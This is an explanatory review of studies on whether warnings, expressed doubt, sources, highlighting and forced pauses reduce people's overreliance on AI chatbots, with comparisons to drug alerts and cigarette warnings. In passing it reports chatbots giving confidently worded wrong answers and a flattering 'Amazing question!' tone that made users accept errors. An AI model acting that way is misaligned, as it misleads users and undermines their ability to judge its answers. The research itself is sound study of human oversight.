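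The first-person wording raised the share of questions people got right from 63.9% to 72.8%. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw it accepted 52% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 67% in the group that saw no expressions of doubt. They rejected about 10% of its right answers, compared with about 12%. Overreliance therefore fell without a rise in underreliance. The impersonal wording had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

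But the researchers had placed the doubt at random, so it was as likely to introduce a right answer as a wrong one and couldn't have helped anyone tell which answers to reject. The rule about when doubt helps may explain the result. People without AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, got 74.2% of the questions right, while the AI got 50%, so almost anything that made people rely on the AI less would have helped. Even with the first-person wording, people who had the AI did no better than those without it.

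Adding doubt to answers at random could easily do harm with a more accurate AI. In the group shown impersonal wording, doubt raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, adding doubt to 100 of its answers would give people one or two more right answers where the AI was wrong and about ten fewer where it was right. By the same rough calculation, the first-person wording would lead to about two fewer right answers overall.

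The doubt did prompt some checking. People who saw the first-person wording said they had searched the web for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. They were also less willing to use the system again than people who saw no doubt (2.91 compared with 3.25 on a five-point scale), which gives companies a commercial reason to keep their chatbots sounding sure.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

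Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that reasons mostly made people more trusting, though one might expect them to help people spot mistakes. The 308 participants answered obscure factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

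| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the questions were chosen to be ones that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, which most warnings fail to do.

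Explanations may still help when a chatbot is usually right. If these acceptance rates held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would answer about 72% of questions correctly with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both, compared with 63% with neither. People who are less accurate than the chatbot gain from trusting it more, even if they also trust its mistakes more. With Theta, which was right only half the time, sources alone gave the best score.

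The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Participants were right 60% of the time when they clicked, compared with 49% when they didn't. Clicking wasn't randomly assigned, so that gap may partly reflect the kind of person who checks sources. Some participants judged an answer by whether it had links, and one wrote that answers with sources seemed "more credible". The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant pages could make a wrong answer look better without helping anyone correct it.

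An explanation can also distract people from the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) studied people who checked claims with help from an AI system and could easily inspect the evidence behind its verdicts. They relied on that evidence throughout, but consulted it less often when the system also gave a written explanation. They went back to it when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

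Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of its explanations for right answers did. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half the population in Brazil. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

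A contradiction is a promising cue because it is much more likely to appear when something is wrong. Software could look for contradictions and point them out, which might help the many people who missed them. But the evidence so far comes from only three questions, and people may have found those answers less plausible for other reasons.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

A long answer can contain one false sentence among ten true ones, and highlighting could show people where to look. Whether it helps seems to depend on the method for choosing which words to highlight.

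In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with AI answers that were right half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. A control group saw no scores. None of the three formats made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

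The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the control group). In Bo and colleagues' experiment, similar highlighting had made people more cautious. One difference is that people in that experiment answered alone first, so they had their own answer to return to. People who saw scores for each reasoning step opened fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

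Unmarked text may also reassure people more than it should. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may assume any text without a highlight has been checked. This could explain why shading a few words increased agreement, but Villavicencio and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Highlighting did much better in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people in Japan answered quiz questions about a fictional company, using AI-written answers in which the researchers had planted errors. They could also open the company documents. They got 78% of the questions right without highlighting and 84% when suspect sentences were highlighted in one colour. They got 88% right when statements that contradicted the documents were in one colour and statements the documents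 didn't support were in another.

These highlights worked well because they were nearly always right. The detector, GPT-5, compared each of 605 sentences with the documents. It flagged all 104 planted errors and only 19 of the 501 sound sentences. Only about 15% of the highlighted sentences were therefore sound, and a reader with the documents to hand could easily be right more often than that.

Kamei and colleagues then reversed the detector's labels on some answers, so the highlights marked correct sentences and missed the errors. People got 79% of the questions right when the labels were reversed and 90% when they were accurate. This test was exploratory and used different questions for the two sets, but the result fits the idea that the benefit comes from accurate highlights, not from highlighting itself.

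Adding a written explanation of each highlight did not raise scores further (87%), but people ranked that version the most useful. They also seem to have opened the documents less often with it, though the evidence is weak. The study had only 12 participants, too few to show how people in general would respond. Its detection task was also unusually easy because the documents contained all the necessary information.

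### Guessing what a chatbot finds hard

Another approach is to tell people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Without that information, people have to guess, and *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that they don't guess very well.

The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button to search the web, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict or a detail is easy to miss. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 as correct, but many sources give 2000, when Estonia established a legal basis for access without calling it a basic right.

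After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. Those who rated a question as harder were much less likely to have accepted the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right, and they did slightly worse overall. However, participants gave these ratings after choosing their answers, so some who had rejected the chatbot's answer may have justified that choice by rating the question as harder.

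When people could search, whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether they checked its answer. Eighty-two people looked something up on ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which websites disagree. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

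The chatbot's warm tone acted as a misleading cue. Half the participants had a version that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!", and they agreed with its wrong answers significantly more often than people with a neutral version did. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect on right answers was not significant (p = 0.057), but it was almost as large as the effect on wrong answers, so warmth probably increased reliance on both.

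A good description of a model's failures should do better than these guesses because it would be based on the model's record. "This chatbot often confuses similar events when sources disagree" would have suited the internet question. By the rule, such a description helps if people can recognise the questions it covers and do better on them than the chatbot. People could recognise the risky health questions in Ayre and colleagues' trial. Yazan and colleagues' study shows why a description might be useful, but it didn't test whether one works, because nobody was given one.

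### Does a model's confidence track its errors?

Confidence scores, highlights and phrases like "I'm not sure" can pick out wrong answers only if the system is less certain when it is wrong. Calibration, which researchers often measure instead, doesn't guarantee this. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that is right on 80 of 100 questions and labels every answer "80% confident" is perfectly calibrated, but its score, like a fixed warning label, doesn't help users tell wrong answers from right ones.

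Three common ways of estimating uncertainty each have a weakness. The first uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. A low probability may mean that a fact is doubtful, or only that several phrasings would work equally well. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on 17 models and found that those based on individual word probabilities flagged too many true statements. Methods that considered context did better, but still not well enough.

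The second method is to ask the model how confident it is. Villavicencio and colleagues used this method to produce their scores for whole answers and reasoning steps, and note that current methods are often still overconfident when the answer is wrong. A model's wording can also be confident when its answer is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that models tend to produce plausible false answers when they are uncertain instead of expressing that uncertainty.

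The third method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If they differ, at least some must be wrong. But *SpanUQ* reports that this method gives its lowest uncertainty scores to errors that a model repeats every time. If Air Canada's chatbot had always given the same wrong rule about late claims, this method would have rated the rule as reliable.

The risk of people relying on overconfident answers also varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimated this risk for GPT-4o by multiplying how often the model was overconfident by how often people relied on confidently worded answers. The risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English, so wording that companies have tested only on English speakers may mislead speakers of other languages.

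Many of these results come from models that companies have since replaced, and the newest ones may assess their own answers more accurately. But *LoRU* (2026), which presents a newer detection method, still cautions that wrong assessments may lead users to trust errors or reject correct answers.

A detector's flags also become a less reliable sign of error as the chatbot improves. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the chatbot answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the detector flags 160 wrong answers and 80 right ones. A third of the flagged answers are right, so a user who would be right half the time on their own should reject them. If the chatbot improves to 950 right answers, the same detector flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. Now 70% of the flagged answers are right, and the same user should accept them unless they can check.

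For accurate chatbots, then, a flag is more useful as a reason to check the answer than as a reason to reject it, especially if it comes with the relevant passage. A company that has the relevant documents, as Air Canada had its fare rules, can compare each answer with them instead of relying on the model's confidence. Kamei and colleagues' detector made this kind of comparison.

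## Does making people think before accepting an answer repay the effort?

A flag can show people which answer to check, but they can still accept it without checking. Some designers therefore add friction that makes people think before accepting an answer. Researchers call these designs *cognitive forcing functions*, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

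Designers can ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's, delay the AI's answer, or show it only on request. The theory is that people rarely judge each AI suggestion on its merits and instead decide whether to follow it based on their general impression of how good the system is. Someone who already has an answer in mind can compare it with the AI's.

### The first experiment with AI advice

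Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested what to change. In the three forcing designs, people chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

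| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Designs that forced people to think before accepting the AI's answer cut overreliance by a quarter but barely changed the overall score. They also seem to have made people miss some right answers. By a rough calculation from these averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss nearly cancelled the larger gain from reduced overreliance.

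The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91 out of 5) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), though both differences could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues emphasise instead that people did best on the AI's wrong suggestions when using the designs they trusted and liked least, which they interpret as a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity. But catching an AI system's mistakes also gives people good reason to trust it less, so the low ratings may partly result from the designs' success.

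The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants in half by score. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of decisions that got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed thinking more. In the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But for the ingredient alone, the two halves gained almost equally, by 21 and 17 percentage points, so the evidence that forcing mainly helps keen thinkers depends on the measure. The keen thinkers were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones.

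With the ordinary designs in this experiment, people who enjoy thinking more followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, who more often made a different mistake of their own. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the experiment for the opposite claim, that people who enjoy thinking less are more likely to overrely on AI.

### Forcing questions and chatbots

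Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce how much the recommendations biased them, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. When Bo and colleagues left the final answer out of GPT-4o's advice, people followed bad advice less often but also seemed to ignore good advice more often. But *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a chatbot's answers can help them spot flawed claims.

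Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions meant to make people think before accepting longer AI output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with a plan and a draft written by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group only had to press "Proceed". A second group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. A third had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a fourth answered both questions.

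The group asked about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was significant only when compared with the group that considered a failed step, which accepted the most. Neither question, nor the two together, did significantly better than the "Proceed" button, although the paper's abstract says the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Participants nevertheless thought the question about a failed step was more helpful.

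In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the "Proceed" group (odds ratio 0.45), and people were more accurate on flawed drafts than on sound ones. The unadjusted figures show the reverse on both points, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome backwards in one of the analyses. The assumptions group also finished with 45 people, compared with 60 in the "Proceed" group. The researchers had assigned people in rotation, so the groups should have started at about the same size. About a quarter of the assumptions group therefore seem to have dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more willing to think.

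Having people start a task without AI may work better if they have enough time. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee in which early access to a chatbot could anchor which information and positions people later considered. People who started without the chatbot could think more critically about the task, but only when they weren't short of time.

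### Six kinds of friction in a chatbot

Chen and Gero measured the burden that friction places on users. Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one with no AI, and one with each of six chatbots that added friction to every exchange.

One of the six required a prompt of at least 20 words and gave a reply about half as long as the prompt. Another blurred its reply unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which took both hands and made copying impractical. A third replied only with questions, such as "Have you considered...?" Of the other three, one asked users to draft their own response first, one showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time, and one limited each reply to one sentence.

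All six kinds of friction raised people's workload, the time they took and their sense that the writing was their own. A paragraph took an average of 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and 6.6 minutes with the 20-word minimum. On these short tasks, writing with any of the six took longer, on average, than writing without AI, so the friction added more time than the chatbot saved.

People's sense of ownership averaged 2.0 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot, 3.0 with the four-key design, about 4.3 with the chatbot that only asked questions and 4.7 with no AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, their recall of their own paragraphs averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with the one that only asked questions and 0.88 with no AI. Drafting a response first was the only design that didn't significantly improve recall, although it comes closest to asking people for their own answer. Chen and Gero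 suggest this is because the chatbot still gave people finished prose to adopt after they had written their draft.

Some people found ways around the friction. Two participants padded their prompts to reach 20 words, one by adding long strings of repeated letters and the other by pasting in the chatbot's earlier replies. People using the four-key design asked for summaries short enough to remember. One participant objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words", and several others doubted that the help was worth the effort.

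The study didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers, and the topics required no factual knowledge. A stronger sense of ownership might lead someone to check a paragraph more carefully, or to defend its mistakes. The study also doesn't show how people would respond to friction over weeks of use. Several participants wanted to turn it on and off, because questions that helped them form an argument got in the way once they knew what they wanted to write.

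Making answers easier to check may work better than making them harder to get. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. By that standard, a link to the exact sentence in Air Canada's fare rules would probably have helped Moffatt more than a 30-second wait for the chatbot's reply.

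### A tutor that gives hints

A writer may reasonably resent extra work, but students learn partly by doing it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this in a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, students reviewed a topic with their teacher, worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or computers.

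For the practice problems, some classes had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a tutor based on the same model but instructed to give hints, not the answer. The remaining classes had only their textbooks and notes. The school had already assigned students to classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

The table shows scores out of 100. For each AI group, the score is the average for classes without AI plus the researchers' adjusted estimate of the effect.

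| | Textbooks and notes | Ordinary chatbot | Tutor with hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had never had AI. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made almost no difference to exam scores, so it avoided the ordinary chatbot's harm without producing a measurable gain in learning.

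The practice scores also contain evidence of overreliance. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers. Their estimates imply that, compared with working from textbooks, using the chatbot raised students' practice scores by about 36 points on problems it always got right and lowered them by about nine points on problems where its reasoning was always wrong.

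The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to be the main reason for the lower exam scores. Students did not do clearly worse on an exam question when the chatbot had made reasoning errors on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch", most often by asking "What is the answer?", and so missed the practice they needed. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in high school maths, but students could still copy its answers without learning how to reach them.

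Students didn't notice the harm. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. It would therefore be risky to let students decide how much help to ask for.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's design affects how much its users learn. It doesn't show that design works better than a warning, because no class used the ordinary chatbot with a notice such as "Try the problem yourself first." It also doesn't isolate the effect of giving hints instead of answers, because the researchers gave the tutor correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which made it more accurate.

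### An alert that blocked prescriptions

Friction can do harm when it delays something urgent, as a hospital trial of ordinary prescribing software showed. Doctors override most pop-up alerts about drugs, so Brian Strom and colleagues tested one that was much harder to dismiss. The trial began in August 2006 and involved nearly 2,000 clinicians at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

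The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both makes serious bleeding much more likely. The computer blocked any order combining the two for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. These clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or, for one type of pneumonia, by entering that reason on screen. Penn Medicine described the override as "deliberately inconvenient". The other half could place the order as usual, and a pharmacist then phoned them about the risk.

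The block had a very large effect. The researchers' desired response was for clinicians not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the comparison group that would have triggered an alert.

But the hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the alert group had received a drug they needed late or not at all. Two waited one and three days for warfarin, one waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't receive it as a preventive treatment. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by the delays, but the four patients were about one in 13 of the 52 the alerts had involved. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it thought withholding it from the comparison group might be unethical.

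The researchers' main measure could not have revealed the delays, because a doctor who gave up on an urgently needed drug would still have counted as giving the desired response. Testing an AI warning only by measuring overreliance has the same flaw. Strom's team found the delays only because they were also looking for unintended harm. Strom and Schinnar say it remains unclear whether the alert did more good than harm, since nobody had reviewed how many patients who received both drugs went on to bleed.

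### When strong friction is worth it

Whether friction is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much a mistake costs and how much the delay costs. Suppose a share *e* of the AI's answers are wrong, and acting on one costs *L*. Friction stops people from acting on an extra share *c* of the wrong answers, and each delay costs *D*. Leaving aside its effect on right answers, friction is worth adding if

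*e* × *c* × *L* > *D*.

The table applies this rule to a 30-second wait before each answer. It sets *c* at 16%, the drop in overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. If a user's time is worth $20 an hour, the wait costs about 17 cents. The $650 is roughly what the tribunal awarded Moffatt in damages, and the remaining figures are invented.

| Question | Answers that are wrong | Cost of a mistake | Expected saving per answer | Worth a 17-cent wait? |
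| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline refund | 5% | $650 | $5.20 | Yes |
| Airline refund, better chatbot | 0.1% | $650 | $0.10 | No |
| Recipe | 5% | $5 | $0.04 | No |

Making people think before accepting every answer becomes harder to justify as a chatbot improves. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. If a detector flagged a group of refund answers and 30% of them were wrong, making users wait for each flagged answer would have an expected saving of about $31 per answer. Workarounds also reduce the saving, since someone who pads a prompt with repeated letters spends the extra time without catching any more mistakes.

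Delay can cost far more than 17 cents. Someone asking a chatbot how to help a choking child needs the answer immediately, even though a wrong one could be fatal. Friction can also lead people to reject correct answers, and *D* must include that loss. In the drug trial, the ethics board objected because patients missed treatment, not because doctors spent time on the phone.

Strom told HCPLive that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", and gave the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin to a pregnant woman. The example fits that rule well because isotretinoin, an acne drug, can cause birth defects, and acne treatment can usually wait.

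For AI, the closest match is an action that is expensive to get wrong, hard to undo and rarely urgent. Before an AI agent deletes a company's files or sends a large payment to a new account, it makes sense to require someone to enter the folder name or payment amount from their own records. Unlike clicking a "Proceed" button, this is hard to do without looking at what the agent is about to do. People should also be able to quickly reach someone who can override the block, because occasionally the payment will be urgent.

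## Do warnings keep working when they are repeated and errors are rare?

Someone who opens a chatbot ten times a day sees the small print beneath the chat box 3,650 times a year. But in the trials of banners about flattery, the wording of ChatGPT's own warning, and the warning about political persuasion, people saw a warning in only one sitting, so these trials can't show whether its effect would last a month. Todkar suggests that people have learned to ignore AI disclaimers, but tested this with one survey that took less than ten minutes. The evidence on repetition comes from warnings on cigarette packs, in hospital software and in computer security.

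Habituation means that people respond less to a message the more often they see it. It is easy to confuse with learning that the message is rarely worth acting on. One driver may stop noticing a road sign because it always looks the same, while another may notice it every day but ignore it because the road ahead is always clear. A new design might get the first driver to notice the sign again, but the second would soon ignore the new sign too.

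### Ten years of the same cigarette pictures

Canada kept the same warning pictures on its cigarette packs for about ten years. Over that time, the share of smokers who noticed them fell from 55% to 39%, and the share who read or looked closely at them fell from 27% to 17%, according to the ITC Project's *ITC Canada National Report* (2013). Geoffrey Fong, who leads the ITC Project, pointed out that the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty recommends refreshing warnings every two to three years.

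Repetition may not explain the whole decline. The share of smokers who often noticed anti-smoking advertising or information also fell, from 52% in 2002 to 21% in 2011, so the pack warnings had less support from other messages. Some of the smokers who responded most to the pictures may also have quit, leaving less responsive people in the survey.

Both picture and text warnings have similarly lost effect over time in many countries. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* includes a comparison of Canada's pictures with the small text warnings in the United States. The pictures lost more of their effect but still worked better throughout. Australia alternated two sets of pictures, but this doesn't seem to have slowed the decline. In Thailand, however, smokers' reactions to the pictures did not decline for several years.

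Canada changed the pictures on its cigarette warnings in 2012. In *Investigating the Impact of the 2012 Canadian Graphic Health Warning Label Revisions*, Green analysed surveys of 5,929 smokers from before and after the change. More smokers noticed the new warnings often and thought a lot about the health risks, which reduced or reversed the earlier decline in the warnings' effect. Intentions to quit did not change significantly, although more people quit and stayed off cigarettes.

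The new picture warnings were also bigger, covering 75% of the front and back of the pack, up from 50% (Hackworth, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings*). Canada added a quitline number at the same time, and calls to the line more than doubled. So we can't tell how much of the recovery came from novelty alone.

Warnings can keep working even as people pay less attention to them. *The impact of graphic health warnings in Australia* (Scollo, Winnall and colleagues, 2019) describes surveys from the two years after Australia enlarged the warning pictures on cigarette packs and removed the branding. Smokers paid less attention to the warnings as time went on, but they thought more about the risks and more often gave up a cigarette they had wanted. A smoker who no longer looks at a picture of a diseased foot may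 still remember it. Remembering that AI makes mistakes is less useful, because it doesn't help a chatbot user decide which answer to check.

People can also know that a warning exists without noticing it on a given day. In 2024 Canada began putting warnings on individual cigarettes. That August, 73% of smokers in one of Hackworth and colleagues' surveys said at least some of their cigarettes in the past month had carried a health message. In a separate group who answered questions every evening, about 16% reported noticing one on a cigarette that day. The questions differed, so the gap is only a rough guide. Still, a survey asking chatbot users whether they have ever seen a small-print warning could easily overstate how often they notice it.

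### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite override rates from 49% to 96%. At a large teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

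Most of those overrides were probably reasonable. When the hospital's pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended action on only 3.2% of them. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts against patients' records and found that 7.3% were clinically relevant. They had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts may be higher. At that rate, a doctor would receive about 13 irrelevant alerts for every relevant one and have good reason to expect the next one to be irrelevant.

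The relevant alert looks much like the others. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often in a group of US primary care practices. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate, and some of these put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Ancker and colleagues studied whether doctors ignore alerts because they are used to them or because they get too many useless ones. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received more than 1.2 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening and accepted about one in five. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that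 repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that clinicians' responses to them did not decline over time. If familiarity were the main problem, clinicians should have responded well at first and then gradually less. This suggests that a warning can keep its effect for months if people find it useful, and that too many uninformative warnings do more harm than familiarity.

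But the evidence for this is fairly weak. Six reminders are few, and the researchers compared clinicians who happened to receive different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them may explain the results. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple account of overload. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

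Removing unimportant alerts may help people heed the rest. The practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out many such alerts, and their clinicians accepted 40% of those that remained, compared with about 12% at the teaching hospital. The practices and the hospital differed in many other ways, so screening may not account for the whole gap.

People who get too many false alarms may also switch them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from devices that track patients' pulse, breathing and other vital signs. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, and in some hospitals staff deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms. Chatbot users might also turn off a prompt, if they can, after repeated needless interruptions.

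### Security warnings that change their appearance

In work published in 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they viewed computer security warnings over five days. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight. Attention fell much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

The researchers then ran a field experiment in which people saw warnings about risky permissions as they installed phone apps. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings changed appearance. This is better evidence that novelty helps than Canada's new cigarette pictures, because the researchers varied the appearance separately. But the experiment lasted only three weeks, and Australia's alternating pictures suggest that people can get used to a rotation too.

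Many computer users heed warnings they have reason to believe. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. People ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. But they ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear because a harmless site is badly set up. False alarms can't be the only reason people ignored so many, since they ignored only a third of Firefox's certificate warnings, which had a different design.

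A chatbot company could easily change the colour, position and wording of its small-print warning every few days, and more people would probably notice it. But if they checked the answer each time and found it correct, they would soon learn that the new version was no more useful than the old one.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Checking becomes less rewarding as a chatbot improves. The table shows what happens if a "check this" message appears with each of 1,000 answers.

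| | One answer in 10 is wrong | One answer in 200 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 5 |
| Messages on correct answers | 900 | 995 |
| Average checks per error found | 10 | 200 |
| Time per error found, at one minute a check | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The message is wasted nine times in ten with the worse chatbot and 199 times in 200 with the better one. Few people would spend more than three hours checking the better chatbot's recipes to catch one bad one, so someone who stops checking them isn't necessarily careless.

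People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even if finding them is their job. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner. In later experiments, people corrected many such misses when they could go back, but still missed many rare targets in harder, luggage-like images.

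People can also miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability stays constant. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people carry out two flight tasks by hand while an automated system watched for engine faults. People had to notice when the system failed to deal with a fault. They caught 82% of these failures when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. They caught nearly all of them when watching the system was their only task.

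Chatbot users resemble the busy pilots because they usually want the answer for other work. In the experiment, people missed failures about as often with a system whose reliability was constantly low as with one whose reliability was constantly high, so it isn't direct evidence about rare errors. It does suggest that a long period without surprises makes people less watchful.

### Errors in the best current models

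*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current models fail at simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would be right 16 times in a row, with four tries at each of the four questions in a group. On this measure the five models averaged 86%.

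Part of that drop occurs because one mistake in 16 tries counts as failure. If mistakes happened at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the results don't mean that these models get 2% to 4% of everyday questions wrong.

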